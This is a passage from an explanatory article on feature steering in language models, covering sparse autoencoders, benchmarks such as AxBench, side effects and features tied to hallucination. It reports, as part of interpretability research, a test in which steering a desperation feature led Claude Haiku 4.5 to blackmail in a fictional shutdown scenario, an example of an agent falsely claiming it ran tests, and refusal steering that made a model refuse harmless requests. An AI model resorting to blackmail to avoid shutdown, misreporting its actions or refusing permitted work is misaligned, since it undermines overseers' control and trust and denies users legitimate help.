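# Feature steering for fewer hallucinations, better code and legally accountable AI: what works and what does not

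## What is a feature, and how is one steered?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Before each prediction, the model computes many intermediate numbers. Researchers have found patterns in these numbers, called features, that correspond to concepts such as a particular bridge, a mistake in a program or flattery. They can measure how strongly a feature is present at a given moment (reading it) and turn it up or down while the model runs (steering with it). Steering does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

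People want feature steering to make models hallucinate less, to make them better at skills such as coding, and to provide a record of why a model did what it did that is good enough to use in a legal dispute. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that has no support in the source the model was given.

Reducing hallucinations and improving code both require changing the model's internal state, while accountability requires reading that state accurately. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring a model and modifying it as separate goals. The difference matters when a feature is mislabelled. An engineer who steers with it can still count the hallucinations afterwards and keep the change if there are fewer, but a court that relies on it has no such count to check the result against.

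### The residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between token positions, so that the numbers at "bank" can reflect an earlier "river". A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the layer as

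h_new = h_old + Attn(h_old) + MLP(h_mid)

where h_old is what comes into the layer and h_mid is h_old plus the attention module's output. The plus signs matter most here. Each layer adds its output to whatever earlier layers have left, and this running sum is the residual stream. The list of numbers at one layer for one token is an activation. Since the stream is a sum, anyone who runs the model can add one more term to it, and every later layer will take that term in along with the rest. Steering is little more than that.

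### Superposition

In language models, a single neuron (one of the numbers inside an MLP) usually doesn't represent a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. An investigator learns very little from knowing that this neuron is active, and turning it up would affect all four at once.

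The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting those directions overlap slightly. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions causes interference, in which one active feature looks like faint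 activity in its neighbours. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so interference does them little harm.

That was a toy model, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise without it. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, four features, A to D, occur equally often and one at a time, each predicts a different next token, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for A and for B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for both, even though the network has no superposition.

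Steering can do without the full theory. It does need concepts to correspond to directions, a claim known as the linear representation hypothesis, on which an activation is roughly a weighted sum:

h ≈ α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + α₃d₃ + …

Here each d is the direction of one feature and each α is its strength. Barez and colleagues call this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite counterexamples. They define a feature more broadly, as a structure in activation space "whose activation is predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. A direction may be active whenever the concept occurs but have no effect on the output, which makes it useless for steering and misleading as an explanation. A direction that steers well may also be only part of how the model represents the concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that turns a model's refusals on and off, but the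 model may still represent refusal in other places.

### Sparse autoencoders

There may be millions of feature directions, and nobody has a list of them. The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a one-layer model in 2023. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues developed the same approach in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

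An SAE works in two steps. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Subtracting b_dec centres the activation. Each row of the matrix W_enc is a pattern, and multiplying the centred activation by W_enc scores it against every pattern at once. Adding b_enc shifts the scores and acts as a threshold, because ReLU then sets every negative score to zero. The result is a very long list of numbers, most of them zero.

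The decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list:

x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a column of the decoder's weight matrix and has length 1. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a huge sample of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared distance penalises bad reconstruction. The sum of strengths, weighted by λ, penalises the use of many features at once. This second penalty is needed because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can produce the same activation in infinitely many ways. Ideally the penalty would count the active features instead of adding up their strengths, but a count has no useful gradient for training. The directions must have length 1 because an SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening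 all the directions.

Penalising the sum of the strengths pushes every strength towards zero, so the SAE systematically underestimates the strength of features that are clearly present. Newer variants avoid much of this "shrinkage". A Top-k SAE keeps the k highest strengths and discards the others, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate cut-off for each feature.

Bricken and colleagues had worked on a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a commercial Anthropic model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations,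 leaving up to 35% unexplained. Steering can still work, because the unexplained part can be left in the activations unchanged, but anyone using the features to interpret the model will miss whatever that part represents. Templeton and colleagues think a complete set would probably need orders of magnitude more features.

There may also be no single correct dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. The sparsity penalty can also distort the features an SAE learns. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may fail to activate on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction, which lets the SAE use one feature instead of two. An inactive feature therefore doesn't prove that the concept is absent.

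An SAE doesn't name the directions it finds, so researchers label them afterwards. They collect the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and look for what those texts have in common, now usually by using a language model. Templeton and colleagues tested four such labels, chosen because they were straightforward. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score roughly 1,000 activations of each feature from 0 (the label has nothing to do with the text) to 3 (the label fits the text cleanly). The labels fitted strong activations very well but weak ones less well. For example, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fires faintly on other San Francisco landmarks. In a comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons, the features were clearly easier to interpret.

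The researchers could not measure well how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. They did find that the bridge feature responds to the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. This is good evidence for one famous feature, but it does not show whether feature labels in general hold up under harder tests.

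### Adding and clamping

There are two usual ways to steer with a feature. The simpler is to add a multiple of its direction to the activation:

x′ = x + αd

The number α sets how hard to push, and a negative α pushes the other way. Clamping, the method of Templeton and colleagues, instead fixes the feature at a chosen value c. They split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, set the feature's strength to c inside the reconstruction, and add the error back unchanged. Everything except the one feature cancels, so the operation comes to

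x′ = x + (c − f(x))d

where f(x) is the strength the feature had before. Clamping is therefore addition with an α that adjusts itself at every token.

In a small example, activations have three numbers and the dictionary has two features, "bridge" with direction (1, 0, 0) and "weather" with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). The biases are zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as its patterns. For the activation (2, 1, 3), the encoder gives bridge a strength of 2 and weather a strength of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1.8, 2.4). The error, original minus reconstruction, is (0, −0.8, 0.6), and the loss is 1 + 5λ.

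Now clamp bridge to 10. The reconstruction becomes (10, 1.8, 2.4), and with the error back in place the activation is (10, 1, 3). Had the error been left out, the second and third numbers would have changed as well, for reasons that have nothing to do with bridges. Here is the same feature at three different tokens:

| Activation | Strength of "bridge" | After adding 4 × "bridge" | After clamping "bridge" to 10 |
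|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | 2 | (6, 1, 3) | (10, 1, 3) |
| (0, 1, 3) | 0 | (4, 1, 3) | (10, 1, 3) |
| (12, 1, 3) | 12 | (16, 1, 3) | (10, 1, 3) |

Addition preserves the differences between tokens and clamping wipes them out. Clamping to zero deletes the feature.

The toy directions are perpendicular, but according to the superposition hypothesis, a real model's feature directions are not. Suppose the model also had a "tower" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Raising bridge from 2 to 10 would then also raise the reading along the tower direction by 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. Overlaps in a real model are usually much smaller, but there are far more of them, and steering changes feature values by large amounts. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp a feature outside the range observed in the training data to get interesting results. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times its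 observed maximum, at every token position. At around 100 times the maximum, the output became nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

The usable range also depends on the model. The interpretability company Goodfire trained SAEs on DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), steering failed when it started at the first token of that reasoning, and worked only when it started after the model's stock opening, something like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". With some features, increasing the steering strength too far first brought back the original behaviour and then made the text incoherent. Goodfire suggested that the model may register its own confusion and correct course, but had not tested this systematically.

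### Steering vectors and probes

Steering does not require an SAE. If the concept is known in advance, finding a steering vector takes less compute. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes the common method, difference of means, which takes the model's average activations on examples that show the concept and subtracts its average activations on examples that do not.

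v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

Adding αv to the residual stream then steers the model towards the concept. For example, *Steering Awareness* (2025) computes a concept's vector by taking the activation on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracting the average activation for 152 neutral words. The researchers add this vector about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) classifies the main variants. Activation Addition uses a single pair of contrasting prompts, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs. Inference-Time Intervention finds the attention heads (parallel units inside an attention module) whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, and shifts the activations of only those heads.

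Finding those heads requires a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a learned list of weights, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Although a probe is designed to read activations, its weights form a direction that people sometimes use for steering. Sharkey and colleagues warn, however, that probes pick up correlations. A probe for falsehood may have learned to detect something that tends to accompany falsehood in its training examples, rather than falsehood itself.

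*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a large set of unlabelled linear probes, in which the encoder detects features and the decoder generates them. A probe or a steering vector needs new examples for each concept, and somebody has to think of the concept first. An SAE takes a lot of resources to train, but it only has to be trained once and then offers millions of directions, including ones nobody would have thought to look for. For a behaviour already under investigation, Barez and colleagues consider supervised methods such as probes more direct.

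Templeton and colleagues compared steering vectors with SAE features on seven concepts. The vectors matched the features on two and failed on the other five, including errors in code. This is weaker evidence for features than it seems, because they chose the seven concepts for which feature steering already worked and built each vector from only one or two examples of each kind. They say steering vectors may do as well or better with more data.

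### Golden Gate Claude

Most people outside the field first learned of steering through Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Later that week, Anthropic released a version with the feature turned up, which was online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model answered a question about how to spend $10 by recommending a drive across the bridge and paying the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The software developer Simon Willison reports in a post also titled *Golden Gate Claude* that he asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

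Anthropic stressed that nobody had told the model to play a part or retrained it, and called the intervention "a precise, surgical change". That fairly describes the intervention, which changed one direction out of millions, but not its effects, since the bridge turned up even in answers about pelicans. The researchers had labelled the feature purely from the texts on which it fired. The demonstration established that this label also predicted how the model's behaviour would change when they forced the feature on in unrelated conversations.

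A less famous experiment in the same paper both read features and steered one. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed it had, though a transformer cannot do that on request. Among the features active just before the reply, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped it to twice its maximum, the model gave the word and explained that it could not really forget anything. This may not mean that the model had been conflicted about lying, because the feature also fires on text about someone else's dilemma, such as a line about a man named Lambert who is in "a terrible quandary". Templeton and colleagues are wary of such inferences, and distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying.

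## How reliably does steering a feature do what its label says?

A feature's label usually describes the texts on which the feature fires, but the effect of turning the feature up depends on how the later layers process a larger amount of its direction in the residual stream. The label and the effect matched for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They can differ for other features because an SAE's training loss does not measure what the model writes next.

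In a small example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to represent "green". The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute. Both fired most strongly on code about the colour green, were active on the same token of the question, and directly promoted green-related words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

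The two features had different effects because they fed into different later features. The effective one fed into features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The ineffective one fed into features for hexadecimal colour codes, which web pages use. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing this second feature did change the answer, from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

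They then tested whether a strong language model could pick out the effective feature from such descriptions. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, where only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when given the texts on which each feature fires most strongly, the usual basis for a label, which is barely better than guessing. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes lowered the score to 0.446. Replacing those words with a list of the later features to which each candidate connects, ranked partly by how often the two are active together, lowered it to 0.381, and all three kinds of information together gave 0.355. The researchers had chosen the groups to be confusing,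 and ten is not many, so ordinary labels surely do better than 0.457 suggests.

### One direction, several behaviours

Researchers often check a label by steering the feature at a single typical strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tried many strengths, steered with several features at once, and compared the results with those from random directions. They used three small models, mainly Qwen3-1.7B.

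One Qwen feature fires on passages in which a chatbot says it is only an AI. When asked about itself, the unsteered model included such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers. Turning the feature up to a strength of 1,000 eliminated the disclaimers, when it should have made them more common (activations at that layer have an average length of about 1,577). At 500, the model replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, but only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. The result was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where turning a similar feature down replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we", with no loss of coherence on any of the researchers' measures. Such switches may be uncommon. A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent one, but it could hardly have found one, because Qwen's text was already becoming incoherent at the strengths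 that changed its style.

Steering several features at once can also have effects unrelated to their labels. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features labelled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left a tomato soup recipe and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three kept the grammar and replaced the content with placeholders. The size of the distortion doesn't explain this, because random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount rarely had the same effect. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers with the three features suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions.

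In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer well towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third one. Both results contradict the simplest reading of the hypothesis, in which a larger multiple of a direction means more of the same concept and adding two directions combines their concepts. Because he built these vectors by optimisation, they prove that such directions exist but don't measure how often an SAE finds one. Hewitt expects that objection and replies that nobody has explained what would make an SAE's directions more natural than his. He advises distrusting intuitions about directions and testing every intervention thoroughly.

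### AxBench and the prompt

The most influential test of steering is AxBench, a benchmark that appeared in 2025. It measures whether a method can bring a given concept into a model's answers without spoiling them. The model receives ordinary instructions, such as a request for a poem, while the method under test pushes it towards a concept such as baseball. Another model, GPT-4o, then grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

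score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a method gains nothing by forcing the concept in at the expense of the answer. These examples come from *Steering LLMs?*, in which Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma 2 9B with SAE features:

| Feature | Request | Steered answer | Fluency | Instruction | Concept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
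| Alcohol | "Good evening" in French | "Bonsoir", then a warning about excessive drinking | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Poster | Review of a symphony concert | A review full of "orchestral posters" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| China | Places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama | A guide to Beijing | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Training | A house in ASCII art | A house built from the word "hypertrophy" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The most important comparison is with prompting. For each concept in AxBench, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction that goes before the request and tells the model to work the concept into its answers. Prompting easily beat every other method tested, including LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model's weights. SAE steering did far worse than both, and AxBench concludes that even simple baselines outperform SAEs.

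Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 that AxBench had used poor labels. They made new ones from posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their own questions. For each SAE feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired, treated a high share as a prediction that the post has a given tag, and scored the prediction against the real tags. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with almost no measurable effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches of feature and tag for each forum. With the new labels, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench on several forums. Prompting still scored higher, and it also improved with the new labels, perhaps because a tag such as "baseball" is a simpler target.

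Jørgensen and Hansen changed more than the labels. AxBench had used one steering strength for all features, while they tried 20 strengths on each feature and chose the best. They had also picked their features from a dictionary of about 131,000. Even with the old labels, these features steered better than randomly chosen ones, so part of the gain came from choosing good features rather than from better labels. The reply shows that an SAE contains some features that steer well and have accurate labels, but someone who needs a particular concept may not find it among them. The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

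In their favour, AxBench's grader makes mistakes. The house example in the table scored 0 for the concept, although hypertrophy is muscle growth and so is closely related to training. But even Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled" damage to the model, which makes it less useful in production. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compares prompts with Goodfire's Auto Steer, a tool that picks the features to steer with, and also reports problems keeping the steered text coherent.

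If labels are the weak point, choosing an SAE whose features are easier to interpret might help, but two studies suggest that it doesn't guarantee better steering. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, a paper by Wang and colleagues for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, examined 90 SAEs. It found some correlation between how interpretable an SAE's features are and how well they steer, mostly in JumpReLU SAEs with few features active at a time. Jørgensen and Hansen compared sparser and denser SAEs and saw little difference in steering.

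### Side effects

AxBench measures whether steering makes the labelled concept appear in the model's output, but not what else changes. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured those other changes in Claude 3 Sonnet by turning 29 features related to social bias and politics up and down, with steering factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, held up fairly well for all 29 features between −5 and 5, but dropped sharply outside that range.

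Within the safe range, many features did roughly what their labels suggest. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But some features also affected topics outside their labels. A feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" increased gender bias by 10% as its steering factor rose from −5 to 5, and it increased age bias by 13%, although it does not necessarily activate on text about age. The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for the feature about immigration.

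The one encouraging result came from a feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance", which at a steering factor of 5 cut age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without changing accuracy on the bias test. In a smaller comparison on abortion and immigration, prompts had side effects much like those of steering. Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

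The safe range may be narrower than these tests indicate, because a multiple-choice exam cannot detect dull or repetitive prose. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the usual checks for broken text, which test for loops and abnormal length, detected no degeneration in some steered outputs whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal.

Steering for safety can make a model worse at other tasks. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien and colleagues amplified features that make a model refuse requests. The model became better at refusing dangerous requests, but it also refused more harmless ones and scored lower on unrelated tests of factual knowledge and reasoning. Adding a direction to every activation affects safe inputs too. Anthropic had proposed but not tried a remedy called conditional steering, which changes one feature only when another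 is active. If steering reduces hallucinations or improves code, the benefit is hard to judge without also measuring the model's other abilities.

Running all those tests for every candidate feature is expensive, so Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to forecast the side effects. For a small push of size α along a feature's direction d, the change in some later feature j is approximately

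Δu_j ≈ α (g_j · d)

where g_j is the gradient of that later feature, meaning the direction in which it is most sensitive. A direction that overlaps with many of these gradients will disturb many later features. This suggested that cheap measurements made in advance, such as how closely a feature's direction is crowded by its neighbours, might identify the troublemakers.

Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured two things. Stability is how consistently a feature pushes the output in the same direction from one text to another, with 1 as the maximum. Collateral is the number of later features that move noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output. Predictions made before steering correlated with consistency and with the count of disturbed features at between 0.38 and 0.63. Duan then picked new features that the predictions rated as clean or messy and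 steered with them on new texts:

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 | 0.281 |

In Llama, the largest of the four models, screening cut collateral by about a quarter but did not improve stability. The best predictor was crowding in GPT-2, but in Llama it was the size of the feature's direct effect on the next-token scores, so an engineer would have to refit the method for each model. The interventions were also gentle, with a strength of 1 and applied only to the last token. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2, the advantage in collateral faded. People who want a visible change in behaviour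 usually steer much more strongly, and on every token.

### Ordinary neurons

Researchers first argued for SAEs because individual neurons can fire on unrelated things. In November 2026, two groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. That vector can be used for steering, and finding it takes no extra training.

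*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it contributes "John". The neuron's automatic description, which is based on when it fires, does not mention the name. Across the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

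Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, written at Goodfire, which had itself trained SAEs. In a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every pass, and prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Using their written descriptions of neurons, another model could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

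Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests steering with neurons chosen by both what makes them fire and what they output, which avoids the mistake of judging a direction only by when it is active. Whether a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose them, the neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods do. If a vector that needs no training steers as well as one that required a large training run, steering alone is a weak reason to train an SAE. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples.

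### DeepMind changes direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs and released many of those that other researchers now use. In 2025, Kramár and colleagues on the team published a progress update titled *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. A downstream task is a practical job, as opposed to a measure of the SAE's own quality. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's survey of earlier work, Kantamneni and colleagues also found no practical advantage in building probes from SAE features, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with better scores on the standard metrics were not more useful in practice.

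In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team generalised the lesson in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would work on concrete safety problems, using measurable tasks to show whether a method helps. Its rule of "method minimalism" is to start with the simplest tools, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and to add complexity only when those fail. The team objected to using an elaborate dictionary before trying a prompt or a plain steering vector, not to steering itself.

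Some defenders dispute the standard of success. A commenter on the Alignment Forum pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be used, and would have done badly under a rule that work must prove useful within ten years. Another defender, the blogger yogesh, thinks the pragmatic position is an unsuccessful compromise, and argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

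The stronger answer is that AxBench tests SAEs on the wrong job, because a benchmark that starts with named concepts can't measure how well they find concepts nobody had thought of. OpenAI used SAEs for this kind of discovery when it investigated why a model had become misaligned. Its researchers compared misaligned answers with acceptable ones and picked the 100 features whose estimated contribution differed most between the two. They could link some of these features to outrage, fraud and hypocrisy. They then steered with each of the 100 separately, to see whether suppressing it reduced the bad behaviour or strengthening it produced that behaviour in another model. Because they tested every feature this way, a wrong label could waste time but not decide the result.

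Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. It long aimed for a full account of how models work, but now favours research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

### What a prompt cannot do

When a goal is easy to put into words, such as getting a poem about baseball, an instruction works better than steering because the model is trained to follow instructions. But the model can also interpret, dispute or refuse an instruction, and adding one changes the text the model reads, which changes many internal quantities at once. Steering lets a researcher keep the text the same and alter one direction, so any change in the answer must come from that intervention. The researcher can also set the strength of steering numerically and use it to weaken a concept, whereas an instruction not to think about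 something has to mention it.

This makes steering useful for finding out what a model might do in circumstances that a prompt fails to create. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku usually recognised the test and refused to take part. Several features related to desperation fired on similar texts, but only one connected to later features that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Turning up that one feature made Haiku resort to blackmail, and turning up any of the others had no effect. An auditor who chose a feature by its label could easily have tried one of the others and concluded that desperation would not change the model's behaviour.

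## What happens inside a model when it makes something up?

Steering against hallucination works only if the feature has something to do with the cause, and false statements have several causes. One way to separate them is by where the model could have found the right information:

| Kind of hallucination | Example | Where the right information is |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | A birthplace for an athlete about whom the model has no facts | Outside the model |
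| Misremembered fact | The wrong birthplace for an athlete about whom the model has many facts | Possibly in its weights |
| Contradiction of a source | A summary that changes a date in the document, or a caption that mentions a dog missing from the picture | In the input |
| False report of an action | An agent's statement that it ran tests when it did not | In the record of what the agent did |

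Nearly all the experiments below use short factual questions without a document, so they cover unknown entities and misremembered facts. When a model contradicts a document or misreports its own actions, the right information is usually in its input, so a feature for unfamiliar names may not activate at all.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a model has the right answer stored in its weights. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) test this by rewording the question, varying the instructions and changing how randomly the model picks its words, to see whether the right answer ever appears. If it does, they call the error a semantic illusion, after a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark (people answer "two", though they know it was Noah). If the right answer never appears, the model probably never learned it or cannot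 retrieve it.

They tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with trivia questions. Of the questions the models got wrong, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% stayed wrong under every variant, and on 2% the model expressed uncertainty. When the variants included an instruction that allowed "I don't know", the model expressed uncertainty at least once on 32% of the questions, and the share that stayed confidently wrong under every variant fell to 4%. So when these models seemed to lack the answer, telling them they could say "I don't know" was usually enough to make them express uncertainty at least once.

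### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal state that could drive such admissions. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for details such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

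They then recorded the activation at the last token of each name and used ready-made SAEs to see which features were active there. Each feature received a score:

score for "known" = (share of known entities on which it fires) − (share of unknown entities on which it fires)

The score for "unknown" is the same difference with the sign reversed. A feature that fires on 90% of known players and 10% of unknown ones has a "known" score of 0.8 for players. A feature about basketball could score well on players alone, so the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types. They also excluded features that fire on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers.

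In the smaller model, the top "known" feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*. The top "unknown" feature fires on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" feature fired on 53% of the titles and the "known" feature on 6%.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, they steered the chat version of the small model while it answered questions about unknown entities. The model refused almost every time when they turned up the unknown-entity feature. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the weights so that no layer could write in that feature's direction. The SAEs were trained on the base model, before any chat training. This suggests that chat training used a distinction already present in the base model.

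Steering in the opposite direction worked less well. Turning up the known-entity feature reduced the small model's refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. In Llama 3.1 8B, turning up the unknown-entity feature again increased refusals, but turning up the known-entity feature did not reduce them.

The small model's answers about Leo Barnhorst, a player it did not know, show what increasing the strength of the unknown-entity feature does:

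| Steering strength | Answer to a question about his birthplace |
|---|---|
| 0 | Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Germany |
| 200 and 300 | It has no access to real-time information |
| 400 | It could find no information about a player of that name |
| 500 | He is a professional soccer player |
| 700 | It asks for the correct spelling of the name |
| 1,100 | It connects a "Leo Barnhart" with baseball |

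For their main tests, Ferrando and colleagues used strengths between 400 and 550, about twice the length of a typical activation at those layers. The players in their data were basketball players. At 500, the model no longer made up a birthplace, but it named the wrong sport.

The features seem to work partly through attention. In the small model, some attention heads in the later layers attend to a name and retrieve facts associated with it. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they promote words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Turning up the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names, and turning up the known-entity feature increased it. The evidence is weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model, where the top unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in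 one of ten comparisons, versus nine of ten in the small model.

### The default refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influenced one another to produce a particular output.

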